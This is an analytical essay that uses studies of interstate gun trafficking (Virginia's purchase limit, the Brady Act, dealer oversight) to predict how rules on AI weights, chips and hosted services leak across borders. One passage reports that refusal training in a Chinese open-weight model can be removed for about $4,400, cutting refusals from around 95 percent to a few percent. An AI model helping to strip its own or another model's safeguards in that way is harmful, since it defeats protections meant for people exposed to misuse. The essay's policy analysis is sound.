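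South Carolina, the only other state with such a limit at the time, had adopted its own in the mid-1970s. According to the Commission, the state supplied 20 percent of the handguns found at New York City crime scenes in 1973 and 3 percent in 1992. The direction is the same, but much else changed in those 19 years.

Virginia repealed its limit in 2012 and restored it in 2020. The repeal looks like a natural test of whether the limit worked, and the NRA's lobbying arm argues that the limit did not work. NRA-ILA's *New Yorkers Push for Handgun Rationing in Virginia* (2017) reports that ATF traced 1,265 guns recovered in New York to Virginia in the three years before the repeal and 1,259 in the three years after. Virginia's share of New York's traced guns stayed around 8 or 9 percent.

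These counts go by the year when police recovered the gun, whereas Weil and Knox went by the year of purchase. Guns traced in New York tend to be around a decade old, so most of those recovered in 2013–15 were probably sold while the limit was still in force. The figures are evidence against a large and immediate surge, but trafficking of new guns could easily have risen substantially without showing up in them. The same article describes a 2017 indictment over roughly 200 guns that straw purchasers allegedly bought in Virginia for resale in New York. On a wiretap, one of the accused said he could get 20 guns from a shop on any weekday. Federal law requires dealers to report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days, but it doesn't stop the sale.

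### Background checks and handguns in Chicago

The Brady Act created a useful comparison because it changed the rules in only some states. Dealers in 32 states had to start running background checks on handgun buyers and imposing a waiting period. The other 18, including Illinois, already required checks, so any effect of the act on the flow of guns into Chicago had to come from changes in other states. Cook and Braga tested for such an effect using more than 26,000 traced handguns that Chicago police recovered between 1996 and 1999.

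| State where a dealer first sold the handgun | Sold before 1994 | Sold in 1994 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| States that the Brady Act changed | 32.5% | 16.0% |
| Other states | 13.5% | 15.7% |

Before 1994, the states whose rules the Act changed supplied Chicago with 2.4 handguns for every one from the other states outside Illinois. Afterwards, the two groups supplied almost equal numbers. Supply fell most sharply from the South Central states, especially Mississippi, which had been Chicago's main out-of-state source.

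The guns in the first column are older, so more of them may have crossed state lines with their owners. This could explain some of the fall in the out-of-state share, but it would affect guns from all outside states, and the share from states that the Act did not affect rose slightly. Cook and Braga also plotted the guns by year of sale and found an immediate drop when the Act took effect. These findings make the Act a much more likely explanation than the age of the guns. It is harder to say which part of the Act was responsible, since checks and waiting periods began together.

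As in Virginia, the figures are shares. If supply from Illinois and the other unaffected states stayed constant, Chicago received about 20 percent fewer handguns in total. If traffickers replaced every missing gun with one from Illinois, the total did not fall. Cook and Braga had no data on street prices, which might have settled the question. They found little change in the share of Chicago homicides committed with guns in the three years after the Act. A national evaluation they cite found no difference in homicide trends between the states that had to change their rules and those that did not. Criminals seem to have found other guns, or to have already had them.

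Imports to Chicago continued. The gun-control group Brady later said that almost 60 percent of the city's crime guns came from other states, including 21 percent from Indiana. NRA-ILA (2017) countered that Illinois was still by far the largest source, with twice as many guns as the next state. Both can be true, since about 40 percent from Illinois is roughly twice 21 percent from Indiana. Cook and Braga counted only handguns, so Brady's higher figure doesn't prove that the Act's effect faded.

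Background checks also don't stop buyers with clean records. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* describes a 2022 operation that moved guns from Mississippi to Chicago. One member bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols from a single dealer in five transactions between April and July. A limit of one handgun a month would have held that buyer to four over those months.

### The end of the federal assault weapons ban

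In Virginia and under the Brady Act, rules became stricter in places that supplied trafficked guns. Dube, Dube and García-Ponce studied the reverse case, the end of the federal assault weapons ban in 2004, which left California as the only state on the Mexican border with its own ban. Their 2011 draft uses Mexican death records and criminal prosecutions from 2002 to 2006. Washington Monthly's *The expiration of the U.S. assault weapons ban increased homicides in Mexico* (2012) quotes their estimate of at least 239 additional deaths a year in municipalities near the border.

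Violence might have risen near Texas and Arizona for other reasons, such as a change in smuggling routes. The study adjusts for drug trafficking, policing, unauthorised immigration and economic conditions at the US border crossings. The types of gun that Mexican authorities seized are more persuasive evidence. *Are Lax US Gun Laws Spilling Violence into Mexico?* (2011), a summary from the New York University research institute DRI, reports that seizures rose only in the category that includes assault weapons. A general increase in crime or policing would probably have raised seizures of other guns too.

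The result also suggests that a state's ban can work next to a state without one. Smugglers supplying Tijuana, just south of California, could have driven on to Arizona to buy assault weapons. If they had done so easily and in large numbers, violence would have risen about as much near California as elsewhere along the border. The extra distance seems to have partly protected the area around Tijuana.

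According to Knight, a study by Chicoine reached a similar conclusion by comparing parts of Mexico with drug cartels to parts without them. This design is more vulnerable to other explanations. The study covers the four years after the ban ended, which include the start of the Mexican government's military campaign against the cartels in December 2006. The campaign would have increased fighting most in cartel areas even if the supply of American guns had stayed the same.

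Neither study recorded where individual guns came from. Their evidence for the flow is where and when violence rose, so they can't show how many extra guns crossed the border or which kind of seller supplied them.

### Permits and waiting periods

Collins, Greenberg and Siegel (2018) tested eight types of state law in *State Firearm Laws and Interstate Transfer of Guns in the USA, 2006–2016*. For all 50 states over that period, they measured the share of a state's traced crime guns that came from its own dealers. They controlled for permanent differences between states and for nationwide changes.

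Four laws were associated with a lower share of crime guns coming from within the state: waiting periods for handguns, permits to buy a gun, a ban on possession by people with violent misdemeanour convictions, and a requirement that people give up their guns when they lose the right to own them. Each additional law of any type was associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in that share. Boston University reports that the four laws together could reduce a state's in-state crime guns by 13.7 percent.

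Collins and colleagues interpret the lower share as a sign that the laws made local guns harder to get. This is plausible, but a rise in imports could also lower the share. In a state where police trace 100 guns to local dealers and 50 to dealers elsewhere, the in-state share would fall by 1.6 points if local dealers supplied about 7 percent fewer guns, which would be a success for the law. It would fall by the same amount if imports rose by about 7 percent, which would be a sign of leakage. Researchers would need the number of guns as well as the share to tell these apart, and even the numbers depend on how many guns police choose to trace.

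### Knight's estimates for individual laws

Knight also estimated the effect of each anti-trafficking law separately, using the same 2009 flows between pairs of states. The first six rows below come from an index by Mayors Against Illegal Guns and the last five from one by the Brady Campaign, both gun-control groups. The percentages, converted from Knight's coefficients, are the change in guns from a source state that has the law, relative to guns bought in-state.

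| Law in the source state | Change in guns supplied | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners must report lost or stolen guns | 41% fewer | Yes |
| State penalties for straw purchases | 32% fewer | Weakly |
| Cities may pass their own gun rules | 28% fewer | Weakly |
| Checks at gun shows | 10% fewer | No |
| Permit needed to buy a gun | 1% fewer | No |
| State inspections of dealers | 4% more | No |
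| Owners must report lost or stolen guns (second index) | 54% fewer | Yes |
| Security precautions required in gun shops | 34% fewer | Yes |
| Dealers must keep records | 13% fewer | No |
| One handgun a month, no exceptions | 34% fewer | No |
| One handgun a month, two or more exceptions | 44% more | Yes |

The last row appears to contradict Weil and Knox. States that limited handgun purchases but allowed several exceptions supplied more guns to other states than the rest did. Exceptions may weaken a limit, but they can't explain why a state with a weak limit would supply more guns to other states than a state with no limit.

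More likely, states adopt these limits because traffickers are already buying guns there. Virginia passed its law after it became known as a leading supplier of New York's illegal guns. Its exports could fall by half and still be higher than those of a typical state with no limit. Comparing states in a single year would then make the law look harmful even if it had worked. Weil and Knox avoid this problem by comparing Virginia before and after the law.

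The estimate for limits without exceptions is too imprecise to be useful, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 70 percent fewer guns to about 50 percent more. Strict states also tend to have many of these laws at once, so the laws' effects are hard to separate. For example, Knight finds that gun permits have practically no effect, while Collins and colleagues associate them with a lower in-state share.

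The requirement to report lost and stolen guns has the most consistent effect. The effect is significant in every version of Knight's regressions, including those that compare only the out-of-state sources of each destination state's guns. The rule plausibly works because a straw purchaser who never reported a theft would find it harder to blame one when investigators call. But the states with this rule could easily differ from the others in ways that Knight did not measure, and no study has followed flows before and after a state adopted it in the way Weil and Knox did for Virginia.

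### Oversight of dealers and lawsuits against them

Seller accountability means holding dealers responsible for whom they sell to, through inspections, licence conditions or lawsuits. The approach is attractive because a small number of dealers sell a large share of crime guns. Cook and Braga report that in 1998, just over 1,000 dealers, or 1.2 percent of those with a federal licence, had sold 57 percent of the guns that ATF traced.

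Some of those dealers are simply large. In California, which records handgun sales, 13 percent of dealers made 88 percent of them between 1996 and 1998. A busy shop in a high-crime area will also sell more guns that end up in crime, even if its staff are careful. But California dealers with similar sales had widely different numbers of traces. Cook and Braga note that the study behind these figures did not test whether chance alone could explain the differences.

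Gun trafficking within states was 64 percent lower where dealers faced strict rules and close supervision, according to Everytown, citing a 2009 study by Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli. The study compared 54 US cities using trace data, state laws and a survey of how police agencies enforced the rules on gun sales. Regulation of private handgun sales was also associated with less trafficking. Permit laws seemed to help until the researchers adjusted for local gun ownership, and limiting buyers to one handgun a month made no visible difference.

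The study measured trafficking within states, so it does not directly show that oversight reduces exports, though a dealer who refuses suspicious customers will presumably also refuse those who plan to take the guns north. The result for purchase limits is also consistent with a difference between local and interstate trafficking. Someone supplying local criminals can buy a gun or two at a time, but someone driving to New York makes more money per trip by carrying many guns. The more serious weakness is that the researchers compared cities at one point in time. Cities that supervise dealers closely may have less trafficking for other reasons. Knight also finds no effect of state inspections on the flow between states.

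A destination city or state can sue gun dealers in other states, even though it cannot inspect them. In 2006 New York City sued 15 dealers in states with weak gun laws after identifying them as sources of guns recovered in the city. Many settled and accepted outside monitoring of their sales. Webster and Vernick later found that guns from the dealers they studied became much less likely to turn up in New York. This is one of the few results on a destination's action against out-of-state sellers, and it came without any change in the source states' laws.

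There are two reasons for caution. The city chose dealers with unusually many traces, and some of them would probably have had fewer in later years anyway. Traffickers could also have moved to other shops, which would not show up in a study of the sued dealers. Such moves are a bigger problem for lawsuits than for state laws, because switching shops within a state is easier than switching from Virginia to Georgia.

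Congress has also made such suits difficult. The Tiahrt Amendment, a provision on ATF's trace data, bars plaintiffs from using the data as evidence in state courts. Miller (2010) argues in *Lawyers, Guns, and Money* that this restriction is unconstitutional. A separate federal law from 2005 protects gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes others commit with their products. It has an exception for companies that knowingly break gun sales laws.

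Mexico tried to use that exception against American manufacturers, arguing that they had helped dealers supply traffickers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided illegal sales. The ruling makes it hard to sue companies further up the supply chain merely for knowing that some dealers break the law, but the exception still applies to a dealer who knowingly makes illegal sales.

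### Ranking the evidence

Limits at the point of first sale have the strongest evidence. In Virginia and in the states that the Brady Act changed, the law took effect on a known date, and the share of traced guns that came from the affected source then fell by about half. The end of the assault weapons ban provides evidence from the removal of a rule. It is still uncertain how many guns traffickers replaced from elsewhere, and therefore whether criminals at the destination ended up with fewer.

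This uncertainty matters more for a rule in one state than for a rule in many. When Virginia acted alone, traffickers could drive to Georgia. The Brady Act covered 32 states at once, so Chicago's traffickers had fewer easy alternatives in other states, but they could still buy guns in Illinois.

Seller accountability ranks second. The 64 percent difference between cities is large, and the New York lawsuits at least allow a comparison over time. But the 64 percent figure is for trafficking within states, and the lawsuits involved only a few dealers, whom the city had chosen because many guns had been traced to them.

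Record-keeping is the hardest rule to judge because much of its value is in making other rules enforceable. Virginia could not have enforced its limit without a record of who had recently bought a handgun. Until 1993, the State Police had to destroy records of gun sales after 30 days. The legislature then let them keep records of multiple handgun purchases for a year, which also helped them look for straw purchasers. New York could not have identified 15 dealers without the records ATF uses to trace guns. Cook and Braga found that 11 percent of trace requests in 1999 failed because of problems with dealers' records. They suggest that dealers report to ATF the serial number of every gun they sell, which would speed up tracing without creating a national list of owners.

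In Knight's regressions, requiring dealers to keep records or send them to the state has no clear effect on gun flows, while requiring owners to report lost and stolen guns has one of the largest effects. This may be because a missing theft report gives investigators something to use against a particular buyer, whereas a dealer's records help only if someone looks at them.

All three kinds of rule depend on a gun passing through a shop. A home-made gun has no first retail sale for a state to limit, no dealer to hold responsible and no sales record to trace. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* reports that home-made guns are particularly common among those police recover in San Francisco, which prohibits gun sales.

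## What carries over from guns to AI

A home-made gun can be 3D-printed from a computer file. People can send the file to another state without travelling, and they keep their own copy. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute these files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. California, Delaware and Washington have also acted against printed guns, according to Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*.

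*Is Code Protected Speech?* describes how the company Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged New Jersey's law as a restriction on free speech. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against them. The judges accepted that computer code can be protected speech, but found that the company had not presented enough facts to show that its own code was "expressive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). By August the foundation had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, The Shooting Wire's *SAF Seeks Supreme Court Review in 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

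Published model weights are files too, so a US state that restricted their distribution could face the same objection. Model weights leak much as gun files do, while AI chips leak more like pistols. How far the gun studies apply to AI therefore depends on which form of AI a rule restricts.

### Six properties compared

| Property | Guns | Published weights | Chips | Rented compute | Hosted services |
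|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | A trip for each batch, plus legal risk | Almost nothing | Freight and false papers for each batch, plus legal risk | None, because only data moves | None, because only questions and answers move |
| Copying | Impossible | Unlimited | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible for the user, who never has the weights |
| Original suppliers | Tens of thousands of dealers | Few for the strongest models, many for adapted versions | A few designers, but many resellers | Cloud companies in dozens of countries | Few for the strongest models |
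| Cutting off use after sale | Only by seizing the gun | Impossible in practice | Only by seizing the chip, at present | Easy for the provider | Easy for the provider |
| Tracing | Usually possible, to the first retail sale | Very hard once copies spread | Partly possible | Possible through the customer's account | Possible through the customer's account |
| Need for possession | Yes | A copy, or access to someone else's | No, because users can rent | No | No |

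The weights column covers models that their developers have published. Weights kept on a developer's own servers behave like a hosted service unless someone steals or leaks them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft.

The largest difference between guns and AI models is that models can be copied. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that moving a model between jurisdictions is trivial, and that anyone anywhere can obtain open weights. Chips are easier to control, as Sastry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it or refuse to rent it out, and two customers can't use the same computing power at the same time. Neither limit applies to a published file, and copies survive even if the original website deletes the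 file. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Investigators could eventually learn more from tracing a chip than from tracing a gun. ATF can trace a gun only after police recover it, and the trace ends at a sale that may be years old. A location check would show roughly where a chip is now. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, favours a method that times signals between the chip and trusted servers. It concludes that such checks are affordable and would generate leads for investigators, but have significant shortcomings. The checks are not yet compulsory. In November 2026 the Senate was still considering adding the Chip Security Act, which would require them, to its annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking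 Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

Remote use of AI chips has no counterpart in the gun studies. An armed robber needs the gun in hand, so keeping guns out of a state keeps them from its robbers. An AI developer needs only the results of a computation, and the chips that perform it can be in another country. A government could therefore stop every smuggled chip at the border and still fail to prevent the use it was worried about.

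### A worked example with two border costs

In Knight's formula, effective stringency depends heavily on how hard it is to cross a border. Suppose two jurisdictions are the same size, one has a strictness of 10 and the other has no rule, and the sensitivity to each point of strictness, γ, is 0.3. The formula compares the supply reaching the strict jurisdiction with the supply it would get if neither had a rule, then gives the uniform rule that would produce the same reduction.

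| Step | Border cost 3 | Border cost 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply from home: e^(−0.3 × 10) | 0.0498 | 0.0498 |
| Supply from the neighbour: e^(−border cost) | 0.0498 | 1 |
| Total supply | 0.0996 | 1.0498 |
| Total supply with no rules: 1 + e^(−border cost) | 1.0498 | 2 |
| Total supply ÷ total with no rules | 0.09485 | 0.52489 |
| Effective stringency: −ln(previous row) ÷ 0.3 | 7.9 | 2.1 |

With a border cost of 3, the strict rule works like a uniform rule of 7.9. Half the remaining supply comes from the neighbour, but the total is still less than a tenth of what it would be without rules. With a border cost of 0, the same rule works like a uniform rule of 2.1, and 95 percent of the supply comes from the neighbour.

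These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The sensitivity is more than twice Knight's estimate for guns (0.130 per law), and the border cost of 3 is lower than Knight's 4.287. With Knight's two estimates, the strict rule works like one with a strictness of 9.7, and removing the border cost reduces that to 3.5.

Tightening the rule at home does little to make up for an open border. When the border cost is 3, doubling the strict jurisdiction's strictness from 10 to 20 raises its effective stringency from 7.9 to 10.0. When the border cost is 0, the same change raises it only from 2.1 to 2.3, and no rule at home, however strict, can raise it further. Additional lax jurisdictions reduce effective stringency even more. With nine of them instead of one, and no border cost, a strictness of 10 has an effective stringency of 0.3.

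Even an effective stringency of 2.1 is probably too high an estimate for a downloadable file. In Knight's model, traffickers differ in which source suits them, so closing a source makes some of them quit. But copies of a file are identical, so if a government closes one download site and an equally convenient one stays open abroad, almost nobody has a reason to give up, and effective stringency is close to zero.

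### Where the model fails for AI

Traffickers bear the cost of crossing the border for every gun they bring into New York, but a file of AI model weights needs to cross only once because it can then be copied. If someone spends $1 million getting the weights out of a guarded data centre and 10,000 people then use copies, the crossing has cost $100 per user, and each new user lowers the average. People at the destination can also send copies elsewhere, making it a new source.

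A rule in the source jurisdiction therefore has to come before a model is published. Virginia's handgun limit could reduce exports because traffickers kept needing new guns, but a government that restricts a model after its release has no continuing supply to cut off. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can remove a model, but copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere remain. The rule can still affect later models, which matters where users want the newest model because old ones fall behind. It helps less against a model that was already capable enough to be dangerous when it came out, since its copies stay as capable as they were.

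Hosted AI services are easier to control after the sale than guns are. A gun dealer has no control over a gun once it is sold, but an AI provider can refuse the next request from a customer it has served for months. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined four large providers and found that they can identify accounts, restrict service by region and suspend customers. A provider can also correct a fault in its model for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

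The number of suppliers matters too. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 46,072 licensed gun dealers and 5,929 pawnbrokers. ATF made 8,472 compliance inspections that year, about one for every nine licensees other than collectors, and 83 of them led to a recommendation to revoke the licence. Nvidia, by contrast, designs most of the leading AI chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them, so a government can set conditions for almost the whole supply through very few firms.

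This advantage weakens further down the supply chain. One of the CSET researchers told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that designers often don't sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and it could be smuggled at any of these sales. Even when there are few suppliers, a government can regulate only those it has power over. The United States can give orders to an American developer, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, but it has no comparable authority over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

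### Predictions for weights, chips and services

**Rules restricting published model weights will probably leak almost completely.** If a state bars local websites from offering a model, anyone who still wants it can download it from elsewhere with almost no extra effort or expense. Outside supply then replaces nearly all of the lost local supply, so the leakage rate is close to 100 percent.

The prediction applies to people willing to ignore the rule. A bank or hospital with lawyers may obey it even if the weights are easy to download. Bengio and colleagues also think that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. A rule on published weights could therefore reduce ordinary use considerably while barely affecting the people it was mainly meant to stop.

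**Controls on chips will probably leak, but only partially.** Chips fit Knight's model best, because each one has to cross the border and each shipment carries expense and legal risk. Smuggling can still happen on a large scale. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, although such estimates are very uncertain because investigators can count only the schemes they detect.

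The prediction can be tested by comparing prices. The trafficker who bought guns in Virginia sold them in New York for about three times as much. If chip controls add significantly to smugglers' costs, smuggled chips should also sell for more at their destination than the same chips do where they are legal. If the prices are nearly equal, either the controls cost smugglers little or buyers have found good substitutes, such as renting chips.

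Partial leakage may also weaken a chip rule less than a gun rule. One smuggled gun is enough for a robbery, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips at one site or several linked ones. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which makes it hard to hide. A control that lets through a fifth of the chips could still prevent the largest training projects. It would do much less to stop people from running a finished model, since one copy may need only a few dozen chips.

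**Leakage of services should depend on how well providers check their customers.** Distance doesn't make a service harder to use, so the provider's checks are the only barrier to using it across a border. Asking only for an email address creates almost no barrier, while verifying who owns a company and watching for unusual use could create a high one. The same applies to rented compute, because cloud companies can run the same checks.

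Existing checks have clear limits. Ansari rated each method of control against twelve types of adversary, which differ in skill and in their role, such as developer or user. Account identification and regional restrictions were each relevant to six types, and each was adequate against two, partly effective against two and inadequate against two. One reason is that identifying an account doesn't necessarily reveal who is behind it. Someone can open an account for a person the provider would refuse, much as a straw purchaser buys a gun. The provider may still notice later, because the hidden customer has to keep using the account.

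The least careful provider matters more than the average one, because customers whom one company turns away will look for another with a comparable product. They have many places to look. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count of 30 countries where cloud companies rent out graphics processors, the chips that most AI runs on. Even if every provider checked its customers carefully, people could turn to open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues put less than a year behind the best closed ones. Strict checks can therefore keep people away from the newest models more easily than from AI in general.

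### Objections to the analogy

Guns do harm where they are used, so Knight can judge stricter laws by armed robberies in the state where trafficked guns end up. Many harms from AI can occur far from the person using it. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and cyberattacks, all of which can be carried out from another country.

Blocking local access may then mostly protect people abroad. Suppose 3 percent of the world's AI-assisted fraudsters live in one country, and that fraudsters everywhere choose their victims without regard to borders. Even if the country's rule had a leakage rate of zero and stopped all the fraudsters there from using AI, such fraud against its residents would fall by only 3 percent.

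This is a strong objection to using gun data to judge rules against fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. For those harms, as for carbon emissions, the worldwide total is what matters. The objection is weaker for rules that protect users themselves, such as those on companion chatbots, because these rules succeed if residents get the safer product.

The objection also applies less to rules on suppliers than to rules on users. If a jurisdiction is home to a leading developer, the precautions it requires before a model is released can protect people everywhere. The gun studies offer some support for regulating suppliers, since their best evidence is about limits on the first sale in the source state. But a developer in another country may still supply a model without those precautions.

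Gomes objects that restrictions can make AI use harder to see without reducing the risk in proportion. Users who lose access to a monitored service may turn to foreign providers, unapproved tools or models on their own computers, where nobody can audit what they do. Some of Virginia's gun traffickers likewise switched from dealers to private sellers, and ATF's traces don't cover private sales.

The evidence for this objection shows that evasion occurs, but not how much of the original use it replaces. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. An organisation counts towards that figure whether one employee ignored the ban or thousands did. To estimate a leakage rate, researchers would need to know how many employees kept using the tools and how many stopped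 because of the ban.

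## How model weights cross borders

A developer who publishes a model normally uploads the weights to a hosting site, and after that other people can copy and share the file without the developer's help. The file's size is only a small obstacle. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a home connection of one gigabit per second can download in about 19 minutes. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces the model's quality somewhat but shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

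### From release to local use

Governments have some power at every stage between a model's release and its use in a place that restricts it, but that power shrinks as copies spread.

| Stage | What a government can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Require tests or a licence from developers in its territory | Stop a developer abroad from publishing |
| Hosting site | Order a site within its reach to remove a model or refuse local visitors | Recall copies people have already downloaded |
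| Further copies | Prosecute a host it can identify and reach | Find most private copies |
| Modified versions | Require sellers to disclose which model they built on | Reliably recognise a version with a new name |
| Local running | Set rules for its own agencies, contractors and regulated companies | See what happens on a private machine |

The leading hosting site, Hugging Face, is an American company, so the United States has more power over it than other countries do. Other countries can ask it to act or can block it, as China has done since 2023. Chinese developers still publish many of their models there, and people in China can get much of the same material from mirror sites and from ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site.

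Anyone with the weights can also train them a little further (fine-tuning) and publish the result under another name. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity did this with DeepSeek's R1 model so it would answer questions on subjects China censors. A law against "DeepSeek models" would have to specify whether it covered Perplexity's version and any versions made from it.

### Licences that excluded European users

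Meta has used licences to try to keep some of its open-weight models out of the European Union. In July 2024 it announced that it would hold back its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. The licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there no rights in the image-processing models, but it did not exclude them from the text-only ones. The Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, all process images, so the exclusion covered all of them. The Chinese company Tencent has excluded Britain and South Korea as well as the EU from the licences for some of its models.

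Meta denied EU visitors access to the models on its own Hugging Face pages, but other accounts on the site posted compressed and fine-tuned versions. Nobody seems to have counted how many Europeans used them. Hugging Face doesn't break down its public download totals by country, and people who run a model at home have no reason to report it. Meta's terms also allowed Europeans to use finished products that contained the models.

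The exclusion matters more to a European company. A business that builds on weights it has no right to use risks a lawsuit from Meta, and it can easily avoid that risk because other developers, including DeepSeek and France's Mistral, publish models without such a clause. The licences have probably kept these models out of many European companies' products but done little to stop people in Europe from running them on their own computers. This is weak evidence of how effective EU law is, since Meta chose to withhold the models and the EU had not banned them.

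### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Italy's January 2025 order against DeepSeek concerned personal data, so it applied to the company's service. An Italian firm that runs the downloaded R1 model on its own server sends DeepSeek no data, so the order did not require it to stop.

South Korea's privacy regulator also acted against the service. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there on February 15, 2025, and restored them on April 28 after changing its privacy terms. The weights stayed on hosting sites throughout, but the suspension still got the regulator at least some of what it wanted because the complaint was about the company's conduct.

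Most other bans cover governments' own equipment. Texas barred the app from state-issued devices on January 31, 2025. Australia barred DeepSeek's products and web services from federal government systems on February 4, and New York barred the app from state devices and networks on February 10. Governments can enforce these bans because they control what employees install, but the bans don't stop anyone else from using the app.

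In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products but exempted openly published models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. Microsoft had a similar policy. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that Microsoft did not allow employees to use the DeepSeek app, although the company was offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers from its own data centres.

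This distinction makes sense when the concern is where users' data goes. It does not protect against harmful uses of the model, which a privacy rule for the app was never meant to prevent. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

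### Chinese models in American companies

The reports of the South Korean attack appear in a joint investigation that the committee and the House's select committee on China published on November 20, 2026. It mainly examines American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees wrote in April to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefings.

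Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

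None of this is strictly leakage, because no American rule kept private companies from using the models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed. But the case shows how far the models had spread before any restriction, and how hard a later rule would be to enforce. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, and a free download, unlike a gun purchase from a shop, leaves no sale to trace.

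The committees' headline figure is that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year. That figure is worldwide, so it matches the United States' import share only if Americans download the same mix of models as everyone else. It also counts downloads rather than use, and one download can serve millions of customers or none. Nor is it a leakage rate, because there was no restriction for the downloads to offset.

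Companies chose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Their remaining concerns are about the model itself. Bot Mutiny reports that they cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. (The report also accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through their answers.)

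Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a government may require them to, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away. The committees report that for the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, an estimated $4,400 could cut the refusal rate from around 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. A safety rule in the source country may therefore do little to stop determined users elsewhere, even if the developer fully complies.

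The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing because a renamed model, though harder to find than a radio on a tower, as the chairmen say, may be much easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

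The report makes 12 recommendations, which Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises. They include:

- an American initiative to develop open-weight models
- a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
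- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

According to Bot Mutiny, the federal bar would also cover the government's own systems and allow narrow waivers. It would depend heavily on the bill of materials, much as Virginia's handgun limit depended on purchase records. An agency that bought a coding tool built on Composer 2 before the outside developer's discovery could have violated the bar without knowing it.

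### The US export control on weights

The United States briefly had a rule on weights leaving the country. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first US export control on model weights. Developers would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though the rule made broad exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The threshold was about 2.6 times the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta had reported using to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

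The control exempted weights that a developer had published, as well as closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. The Commerce Department reasoned that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks. The exemptions were also practical, because a licence requirement achieves little when a foreign buyer can download an equally good model.

The second exemption would have tied the scope of the American control to the models developers published anywhere in the world. If a Chinese company had released a stronger open-weight model, the control would have shrunk to cover only closed models stronger than that one. Few rules are so explicitly limited by leakage. The design would have avoided burdening exporters for no benefit, but it would also have let foreign developers determine how much the rule covered.

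Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so there is no record of how well it worked. The department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The same document set new licence requirements for chips and the computing power they provide.

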